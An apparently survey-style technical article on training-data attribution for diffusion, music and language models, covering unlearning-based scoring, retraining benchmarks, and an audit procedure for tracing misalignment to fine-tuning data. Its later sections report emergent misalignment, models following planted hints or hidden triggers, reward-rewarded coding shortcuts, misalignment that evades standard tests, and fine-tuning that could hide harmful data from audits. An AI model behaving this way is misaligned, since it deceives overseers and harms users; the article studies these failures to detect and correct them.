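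Other attribution methods also give high scores to the same few training examples for almost every output. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, computed gradient-based scores for four music generators that predict audio piece by piece instead of removing noise. For each generator, part of the score was the same for all the generated music. To test whether this shared part reflected real influence, they deleted the 3,000 highest-scoring segments out of 30,000 and fine-tuned the original model again. The results suggest that these segments do affect the model's output in general. If royalties followed the raw scores, the segments' owners would receive part of every payment.

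Han and colleagues did not test reversed methods, but these can have the same bias. If a training example has a large gradient, its loss tends to change a lot whichever query the model unlearns. There is still little causal evidence of any kind for single tracks. *ARIA* (2026), a framework for checking music attributions, leaves establishing such evidence to future work.

### How MUCS works

In May 2026, Serrà and colleagues introduced MUCS, short for "mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew". It continues to train a copy of the model on the full training set while raising the loss on the generated image. The copy minimises

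$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j L(j;\theta)-\lambda\min\big(L(q;\theta),L_{\text{null}}\big),\qquad \lambda=0.2,$$

where L_null is the average loss of an untrained network. The cap applies separately to each noisy version of the image. Once the loss on one of them exceeds L_null, that version stops pushing the parameters, which prevents unbounded ascent. The run ends when the average capped loss reaches 95% of L_null.

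Below the cap, multiplying the objective by N gives

$$\sum_j L(j;\theta)-\lambda N\,L(q;\theta).$$

This is the perturbed objective from the proof of reciprocity, with an extra weight of −λN on the query. But that weight is large. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of objects, has 50,000 training images, so MUCS subtracts 10,000 times the query's loss.

Only the short run and the cap keep the model close to its starting point. On COCO, unlearning took 109 steps on average, compared with 300,000 for the original training. The retention term therefore has little time to act in flat directions, and the AdamW optimiser also rescales the gradients. MUCS updates only one type of layer, whereas retraining changes them all. The proof is a good reason to use this objective, but it doesn't guarantee that scores from such a run will match the forward counterfactual.

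The scoring also differs from that of earlier methods. A diffusion model's loss on an image varies a lot with the noise added to it. MUCS draws 100 combinations of noise level and noise pattern and uses the same ones for every training image, both before and after unlearning. For each combination it computes

$$\frac{L_{\text{after}}-L_{\text{before}}}{L_{\text{after}}+L_{\text{before}}},$$

and then it averages the results. This measures the relative change in loss. A rise of 0.1 gives a score of 0.33 if the loss started at 0.1, but only 0.09 if it started at 0.5. The noise levels come from the schedule that the model uses to generate images, without the last 30%, which affects only fine detail. Both choices depart from the proof, which concerns absolute changes in the loss used for training.

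### The retest of earlier methods

Serrà and colleagues compared MUCS with seven other methods on CIFAR-10, ArtBench (paintings) and COCO. They generated 20 images per run and used each method to select the most influential 2% of the training data for each image. They deleted each method's 20 selections together, up to 40% of the data, then retrained the model and generated the images again from the same seeds. Six runs gave 120 images per method and dataset.

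They judged each method by its AUC, the probability that an image regenerated after the method's deletions resembles its original less than one regenerated after random deletions. A value of 0.5 means the method did no better than chance. The table shows averages over four measures of image similarity. CLIP and DINO compare image features, and DAS is an influence-function method.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench | COCO |
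|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| CLIP | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| DINO | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| Forward-INF | 0.539 | 0.642 | 0.624 |
| AbU | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |

MUCS had the highest average on every dataset and took about a third as long as DAS on CIFAR-10. Its lead was smallest on COCO, where a DINO similarity search scored nearly as high and took much less time.

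The two older reversed methods did much worse than their papers suggest. Forward-INF's poor results here are compatible with those in its paper, where Ko and colleagues mostly showed that it could find duplicates and the fine-tuning images behind generated pictures. Finding one near-copy is a different task from finding 1,000 images whose removal changes a picture.

AbU's result is harder to explain because AbU matched D-TRAK on loss in the 2024 test, which also used COCO. The two tests used different networks, and the 2024 test retrained a separate model for every query. AbU's performance may also depend heavily on which layers it updates, as it did for music. The CIFAR-10 model takes no text prompt, so it lacks the text connections that AbU originally updated.

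Serrà and colleagues tuned the older reversed methods, AbU and Forward-INF, only on CIFAR-10, but tuned DAS and D-TRAK on every dataset. This may have lowered the older methods' scores on ArtBench and COCO and so explain part of the gap. The difference in tuning cannot explain their low scores on CIFAR-10, where Forward-INF did worst. Serrà and colleagues also wrote their own implementations, although they thank Choi, the first author of the music study, for reviewing the AbU code.

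AbU selected many of the same training images whatever the query. On average, two of its lists for different images shared 32% of their entries on CIFAR-10, 40% on ArtBench and 26% on COCO, compared with 3% to 4% for MUCS and 2% for random lists. This overlap put AbU at a slight disadvantage because it reduced the number of images deleted. On CIFAR-10, 20 lists with this much overlap can cover at most 28% of the data, while random lists cover about 33%.

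In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures in 60 artistic styles, then repeated the fine-tuning 16 times, leaving out a different style each time. For 320 generated images, they tested whether attribution methods could identify the style whose removal most reduced how well the model accounted for the image. AbU identified it for 4.7% of the images, below the 6.25% expected from guessing, while CLIP similarity identified it for 33.8%.

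GUDA works forwards, unlearning one style at a time while preserving the model's predictions on the others, and it reached 45.6%. The comparison favours GUDA somewhat, since it targets whole styles while AbU scores individual pictures. Reversal also stops saving time when queries far outnumber styles. With 320 queries and 16 styles, AbU took 159 hours, compared with 9 for GUDA and 46 for the retraining that both were meant to avoid.

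### Measurement noise and reciprocity

A low AUC may reflect how the losses were measured rather than a failure of reciprocity. When Serrà and colleagues changed one part of MUCS at a time on COCO, changing how they measured the losses reduced accuracy the most.

| Change to MUCS | Change in average AUC |
|---|---|
| Unpaired noise | −19.0% |
| Absolute instead of relative change in loss | −5.7% |
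| Noise levels from training instead of generation | −5.3% |
| No cap, fixed 109 steps | −4.2% |
| Unlearning full transformer blocks | −3.3% |
| λ = 0.1 | −3.2% |
| λ = 0.3 | −2.9% |

With unpaired noise, the AUC falls from 0.757 to about 0.61, slightly below Forward-INF's 0.624. The unlearned model is the same in both cases, so the fall must come entirely from measurement. According to Serrà and colleagues, the earlier unlearning methods all used unpaired noise. That alone could explain those methods' low scores, even if reciprocity held perfectly.

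The benefit of pairing is easy to calculate. Suppose the loss on a training image has variance σ² across noise draws, and the losses before and after unlearning have a correlation of ρ. With *m* draws, the variance of the estimated change is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{m}\ \text{with paired noise},\qquad \frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\ \text{without}.$$

If ρ is 0.99, an unpaired estimate needs 10,000 draws to be as precise as a paired one with 100. Pairing matters most for methods that take small steps, because they change the losses least and keep ρ close to 1. In its original COCO test, AbU used a step size of 0.01. If its curvature estimate were exact, a step of that size would be equivalent to subtracting a hundredth of the query's loss from the training objective.

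The cap affects a different source of error, the size of the perturbation. The cap's contribution is uncertain because the experiment without it also replaced the stopping rule with a fixed number of steps. The AUC fell by only 0.032 in that experiment, close to the standard error of about 0.03 for an AUC of 0.757 from two sets of 120 images. Comparing the same images in both versions may make the estimated difference somewhat more precise than that standard error suggests.

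None of these experiments measures reciprocity, which would require forward scores for the same pairs of images. Serrà and colleagues also did not try MUCS without its retention term, so the term's contribution is unknown. Two of their departures from the proof, the relative change in loss and the different noise levels, seem to have improved the results, possibly because the test depends on how an image looks rather than on the model's loss on it. Relative changes may also help to identify training images that the model fits closely, which would otherwise get low scores because their gradients are small.

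### Attribution fades as datasets grow

An accurate method may still show that no single training image mattered. Dai and Gifford (2026) studied this in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. They used a *diffusion ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data. This design lets them remove the effect of any part of the training data exactly. To delete an image, they switch off every model trained on it.

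For this to work, each image needs its own combination of components, and all the combinations have to be the same size. With four components and two per image, there are six combinations. Switching off components 1 and 2 deletes the image that only those two were trained on, while at least one of the other components was trained on each remaining image. Twenty components, with ten per image, would be enough for 184,756 images.

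For each generated image, Dai and Gifford deleted every training image in turn and recorded the largest change, which they call the *counterfactual radius*. In some experiments, they instead deleted all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. Across 24 ensembles, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the radius shrank as the training set grew. A power law accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the average radius when they measured change in pixels, and 59% when they measured change in image content. In an experiment with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever training image they deleted.

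The decline does not seem to be an artefact of the ensembles. Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on digits and found a smaller radius with 1,024 training images than with 256. The radius still shrank as the dataset grew when they divided the data into 96 random groups and deleted one group at a time, so that each deletion removed the same share of the data. They suspect that larger datasets repeat the same information many times, so the model can learn it without any particular image.

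This limits attribution in both directions. The Hessian of the summed training loss grows roughly in proportion to N, so the first-order effect of deleting one example shrinks roughly as 1/N. The exact reversed score shrinks the same way, because it subtracts the query's loss only once. MUCS scores need not shrink, because the query's weight is λN and the run continues until the query's loss is close to that of an untrained network. On a huge dataset, MUCS could therefore give some images high scores even if deleting any one of them would change almost nothing. Dividing by λN would put the scores on roughly the right scale if the run converged, but MUCS stops long before then.

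The finding is consistent with the successful retraining tests, which deleted hundreds or thousands of chosen images at once. Dai and Gifford limit their claim to single images, people and artists, and note that even very large models occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly. Copyright disputes, however, often concern a single artist. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the law professor James Grimmelmann says that courts will need other ways to assess copying if attribution fails for the models that matter. Whether the influence of individual sources fades in the same way in large language models is still unknown.

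## Tracing alignment failures to training data

The image and music tests each examined a single output. An alignment failure is usually a pattern across many outputs, and the training data that causes it may look nothing like those outputs. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on bad data from one narrow subject makes it misbehave far outside that subject. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, after training on insecure code, answered a message about boredom by suggesting expired medications.

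No published study appears to have traced an alignment failure in the reversed direction, by making a misaligned model unlearn its behaviour and measuring the losses on its training data. Isonuma and Titov traced toxic and false statements, but neither they nor Berdoz and colleagues used a model with a known alignment failure. The studies of misaligned models either estimate influence in the forward direction or measure similarity. Their retraining results are useful because a faithful reversed score would have to reproduce them.

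### Forward attribution of emergent misalignment

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, studied whether some bad training examples cause more misalignment than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, then sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, mostly on other subjects. A second language model rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 9, and answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned.

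Paulo and colleagues scored the training examples with EK-FAC influence functions and with the cosine similarity between gradients, which takes less compute. Both methods estimate influence in the forward direction. They then removed a fifth of the data and retrained, with 12 runs per condition. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

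| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard's task was hard because all the examples were harmful. When Paulo and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet removing EK-FAC's top fifth still reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's. Recognising bad data is therefore different from finding the data that changes behaviour. Similarly, in one setting in *DATE-LM*, removing 30 examples chosen by gradient similarity made a retrained model safer than removing 30 chosen by WildGuard.

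The fall from 45% to 40% is small because the examples are largely redundant. A random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as the full set. Paulo and colleagues found larger differences when they trained on one tenth of the data at a time. The most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points less. The tenths in between followed roughly the predicted order, so the scores were informative across the whole ranking.

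Scores from another model were less useful. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds produced rankings that correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between most pairs of different models, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.6 for a dataset of bad car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Someone investigating a failure should therefore compute the scores on the model that misbehaves, if possible.

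Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, also worked forwards. For two models fine-tuned on insecure code, they compared the gradients of the models' harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A random insecure example had a higher similarity than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model.

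They then removed 20% of Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 mostly harmless-looking examples, choosing those whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers from another dataset. They trained three small models on the rest. The success rate of a standard jailbreak attack fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. When a language model chose the 20% to remove by reading the text, the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46%. This tests resistance to attack rather than emergent misalignment, but it is further evidence that influential data can look harmless.

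### Internal directions and representations

A single harmful answer is a poor description of a general trait, because its topic and wording also affect the ranking. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction inside the model. Let a(x; θ) be the activations, or internal values, at one layer for an input *x*, and let *v* be a direction associated with a trait such as "evil". Apart from the sign, the score of training example *i* is

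$$g_v^{\top}H^{-1}g_i,\qquad g_v=\nabla_\theta\big[v^{\top}a(x;\theta)\big].$$

This is a forward influence function with the activation along *v* in place of the query's loss.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each mixing harmless examples with one kind of bad example (biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong arithmetic). They removed the data with the highest or lowest attribution scores, retrained, and had a language model rate the retrained models for evil and sycophancy. Concept Influence generally separated the data better than ordinary influence functions. This may be partly due to the choice of queries, since the ordinary version used only the one or five worst answers, with no harmless answers for comparison. Paulo and colleagues used both bad and harmless answers and got good results from ordinary influence functions.

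Concept Influence and an influence function each took almost 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time spent estimating the inverse Hessian. A simpler method, which measures how strongly each training example activates *v*, took 57 seconds. It sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, where the training examples look least like the behaviour, but it did well on a set of real conversations. A model trained on all the conversations had an evil score of about 2.3 out of 100. A model trained on only the 5% that the simpler method rated safest scored 0.8 and followed instructions equally well.

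The activation along a fixed direction is a smooth function of the parameters, so it can serve as a query under the proof of reciprocity. A reversed version would add a small multiple of the activation to the training objective, which lowers the activation, and then measure which training losses rise. Nobody seems to have tried this. A retrained model could represent the same trait along a different direction, and the activation along the old one would then no longer track the behaviour.

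*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes representation-gradient tracing, or RepT, which uses neither direction of influence estimation. RepT gives every text a signature that combines the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the gradient of the loss with respect to its internal state at the start of the response. The score is the cosine similarity between the signatures of a training example and a bad output. This score is symmetric by construction, like an inner product of gradients, so its symmetry is not evidence of reciprocity.

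Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 4,750 ordinary examples and 250 harmful ones. Between 97% and 99% of the 250 examples RepT ranked highest were harmful, compared with at most 29% for any competing method. RepT did about as well at finding examples with a hidden trigger. They did not remove the examples and retrain, so these experiments test only detection. The harmful requests in the test also resembled those in the training data, and RepT's signature includes the prompt. Emergent misalignment would be a harder test, because a test question about boredom has little in common with a training request for code.

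### Turning a verdict into a query

A judge's verdict on one answer has no gradient to follow, but its average over all possible answers does. If *r(y)* is the harmfulness rating of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the average is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y),$$

which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so Paulo and colleagues sampled ten per question and weighted the gradient of each by how far its rating was from the mean. With *K* fixed samples, this is the gradient of

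$$C(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)\,\log p_\theta(y_k\mid x).$$

The gradient of C at the original model, averaged over the random choice of samples, is (K − 1)/K times the gradient of J. The constant factor doesn't affect the ranking. But C still uses the old answers as the model changes, so it gradually stops tracking J. A reversed method that unlearns C therefore needs small steps even if the training objective is well behaved.

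With one harmful and one harmless answer, and apart from a constant, the query's loss becomes

$$L(q;\theta)=L(\text{harmful};\theta)-L(\text{harmless};\theta).$$

Unlearning this *contrast query* makes the harmful answer less likely relative to the harmless one. To first order, a training example's contrast score is its score for the harmful answer minus its score for the harmless answer. Suppose example A taught the model to write advice in numbered lists and scores 5 for both answers, while example B taught it to dismiss doctors and scores 2 for the harmful answer and −1 for the harmless one. A ranks first if we score only the harmful answer, but B ranks first under the contrast query, with a score of 3 to A's 0.

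Unlearning a harmful answer without a contrast also makes its grammar, format and subject less likely, which dilutes the signal from the harmful content. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) reports the same dilution in forward attribution of long unsafe answers.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows that unlearning can badly damage a model. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow planted hints towards wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. They then raised the loss on those examples by gradient ascent while continuing to train on normal ones. The share of correct answers that a hint could turn into the planted wrong answer fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, as intended. But accuracy on questions with hints also fell, from 9.7% to 0.7%, far below what guessing would achieve, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.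 On a larger model, the same method reduced the share of answers changed by hints only from 70.3% to 44.7%. Training on normal examples serves as a retention term, but it evidently does not make a long unlearning run safe.

Refusals need particular care. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that making a model unlearn refusals in one subject can cause misalignment in unrelated ones, and that training on a little retained data from the affected subjects largely repairs it. If the harmless answer in a contrast query is a refusal, the ranking will partly reflect which data taught the model to refuse. A safe answer to the same question, similar in length and format to the harmful one, is a better match.

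The evidence for contrast queries is mixed. Reddy and colleagues compared their filter, which uses only unsafe answers, with an older one that subtracts the gradient of safe answers from that of unsafe answers to the same prompts. Their filter worked better, but it also compared each training example with several clusters of unsafe answers instead of a single average, so the result does not isolate the effect of the contrast. A contrast may change how the data is ranked without making the ranking more accurate, just as rankings by loss and by margin can differ.

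### Several training stages

The proof of reciprocity assumes a single objective, but an assistant usually goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and often reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining minimises one loss and ends at θ₁. Fine-tuning then minimises another loss plus a penalty of (γ/2)‖θ − θ₁‖² and ends at θ₂. The penalty represents the tendency of a short run to stay near its starting point. Let H₁ and H₂ be the Hessians of the two losses at θ₁ and θ₂, respectively.

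Reciprocity still holds between the query and a fine-tuning example, with H₂ + γI as the Hessian. A pretraining example affects the final model only by moving θ₁, so the first-order effect of increasing its weight on the query's loss is

$$-\gamma\,g_q(\theta_2)^{\top}(H_2+\gamma I)^{-1}H_1^{-1}g_i(\theta_1).$$

Unlearning the query on the fine-tuned model supplies only the first inverse. It omits the curvature of the pretraining loss and measures the pretraining example's loss on the fine-tuned model instead of the pretrained one. A two-stage adjoint calculation would fix both problems. The researcher would unlearn the query on the fine-tuned model, apply the resulting parameter change as a small push on the pretrained model while keeping the pretraining loss in the objective, and measure the pretraining examples' losses on that model. This requires the pretrained checkpoint and access to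 the pretraining data.

Training stages before fine-tuning may matter a great deal. Paulo and colleagues mention one explanation of emergent misalignment in which the model learned a harmful persona before fine-tuning, and the bad examples only strengthen it. If so, removing either the fine-tuning examples or the source of the persona might prevent the behaviour, but ranking only the fine-tuning data could not reveal the persona's source.

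### Data that the model generates

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers and the rewards they receive. Removing one answer changes the model and therefore the answers it produces in later rounds. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals, *replay* and *intervention*. Replay removes the answer's effect on learning but keeps all the later data as recorded, while intervention lets the altered model generate new data.

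Intervention and replay can give effects with opposite signs. Suppose a model earns a reward in round 1 for taking a shortcut in a coding task, which raises its tendency to take shortcuts by 1 on some scale. If it takes another shortcut in round 2, a stricter test catches it, and the penalty lowers the tendency by 5. The model takes the second shortcut with probability 0.6 if it learned from round 1 and 0.2 if it did not. On average, the tendency ends at 1 − 0.6 × 5 = −2 with the lesson from round 1 and at −0.2 × 5 = −1 without it. Under intervention, the lesson therefore made shortcuts less likely. Replay keeps round 2 as recorded, so removing the lesson always lowers the tendency by 1, and the lesson appears to have made shortcuts more likely.

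Rege proves that replay results do not, in general, determine the effect of intervention, even if they cover every possible sequence of later data. Researchers can still estimate the effect by reweighting the records if the model affects future data only through known action probabilities and the recorded data include every action the altered model might take. For long texts, the weights would be products of many token probabilities, so a few records could easily dominate the estimate.

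A reversed score comes from the final model and a fixed set of recorded texts, so it cannot include the effect of new data. Even to estimate the effect of replaying the recorded texts, it needs the right loss. If an answer received a low reward, training made that answer less likely, so a rise in its ordinary loss means the opposite of a rise for an example the model was supposed to imitate. It is safer to limit reversed attribution to supervised fine-tuning and to study reinforcement learning by rerunning it.

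### An audit of a fine-tuned model

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on 60,000 customer conversations from 40 sources. The model gives dangerous advice in 8% of its answers to test questions, up from 1% before fine-tuning. The company wants to know which conversations are responsible. The following procedure is based on the conditions for reciprocity and the experiments above. Researchers have used many of its parts separately, but nobody has validated it as a whole.

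To confirm the behaviour, the company fine-tunes a second copy of the original model on harmless conversations that match the real ones in length and format. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recommends such controls, along with questions on subjects outside the training data and tests of general ability. If the control gives just as much dangerous advice, the cause is probably fine-tuning in general rather than the content of the real conversations. If the model has become less capable, its bad answers may be mistakes.

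The company builds the contrast query from half of the questions and keeps the rest for testing. Paulo and colleagues found that half of their questions gave nearly the same results as the full set. The query also needs enough answers per question. If 8% of the answers to each question are dangerous, a sample of ten contains none 43% of the time, and the question then contributes little. A sample of 50 contains none only 1.5% of the time. The company should read some of the harmful and harmless answers side by side, because a consistent difference in length or tone would also affect the ranking.

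**Paired runs with a retention term.** Starting from the final checkpoint, the company trains two copies on the original conversations, with the query's weight lowered by *s* in one copy and raised by *s* in the other. Both runs use the same batches, learning rates and fixed preconditioner, and update only the parameters that fine-tuning updated. Each conversation's score is its loss under the lowered-weight copy minus its loss under the raised-weight copy. The loss must be the one used in fine-tuning, including any rule about which tokens count. The runs are too short if the ranking still changes when they are extended.

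**Halving the query's weight** should halve every score when the changes are small. The next term in the score grows with the cube of *s*, so if it equals 10% of the leading term, halving *s* divides the score by about 2.15 instead of 2. A ratio close to 1 suggests that the optimiser is rescaling the query's gradient, as Adam does when it starts without stored averages. The company should halve the weight rather than the learning rate, because halving the learning rate would hide this problem. Erratic ratios suggest rounding errors or other noise. The check cannot detect a badly chosen query or the error from treating removal as a small change.

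To check the calculation, the company adds 100 conversations that teach a harmless quirk, such as recommending a fictional book, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model. It then builds a contrast query for the quirk. If the planted conversations don't rank near the top, the calculation may have the wrong sign, the wrong loss or too much noise. Half of the planted conversations should share no obvious words with the query, because RepT's results show that similarity alone can find obvious examples. Success would not show that the method can trace a behaviour as indirect as emergent misalignment.

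The company picks six sources, two each with high, middling and low scores, and retrains the model without each one in turn. After each retraining, it measures the contrast query's loss and the rate of dangerous advice on the test questions. If the loss doesn't change as predicted, the reversed score is a poor estimate of the effect of removing a source. If the loss changes as predicted but the rate doesn't, the query is a poor substitute for the judge. The comparison needs repeated runs. If the rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, detecting a 5-point change with 80% probability takes about six runs per condition, and detecting a 2-point change takes about 35.

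Finally, the company retrains the model without the top-ranked 5% of conversations, and compares the result with retraining without a random 5% and without the 5% that a classifier rates most harmful. If the unwanted behavior falls more than in both comparisons, that is good evidence that the ranking found something that matters and that a simple content filter would have missed. It would not show that every removed conversation was harmful, or that the rest are safe.

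### False clearance

Suppose the scores pass the halving check and the planted examples rank first, but no source stands out and removing the top 5% leaves the rate at 8%. If the matched control stayed near 1%, something in the conversations still caused most of the increase, and the company would be wrong to rule out its data as the cause.

One possibility is that the cause is spread across the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to remove sycophancy with an attribution method based on internal activations. Removing 60,000 examples did not reduce sycophancy, although in earlier work by other researchers the same method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by removing 30,000. Redundancy has a similar effect, as the bad-advice experiments showed. Removing larger shares of the data would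 help reveal either problem.

Removing examples can also be too weak a test. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to choose 2.5% of a fine-tuning dataset and tried to change how often four models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their responses had strong effects, larger than those of rewriting random examples. The company could therefore fix its model by rewriting top-ranked conversations even if deleting them does nothing. But the model also learns from the new responses, so a successful fix would not prove that the original ones caused the problem.

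Scores can also be too low for conversations that the model has fitted closely. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) shows that when authors are paid according to gradient-based attribution, a developer can reduce their payments by fine-tuning further on their work. Such fine-tuning could also hide harmful data from an audit, even unintentionally. Earlier checkpoints would help, since the gradients were probably larger then.

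Checking results with a second attribution method is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models. Rankings based on gradients, internal states and word overlap agreed poorly with one another. Methods of the same type agreed better, but they may share the same errors.

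The most serious false clearance happens before attribution begins, when the test questions fail to elicit the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. With a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original training data, the rate was ten times higher, at 0.41%. At that rate, a sample of ten answers has only about a 4% chance of containing a misaligned one. The company should therefore include prompts that resemble each source of its training data and sample far more answers to them, because an attribution method cannot trace a behaviour that is missing from the query.
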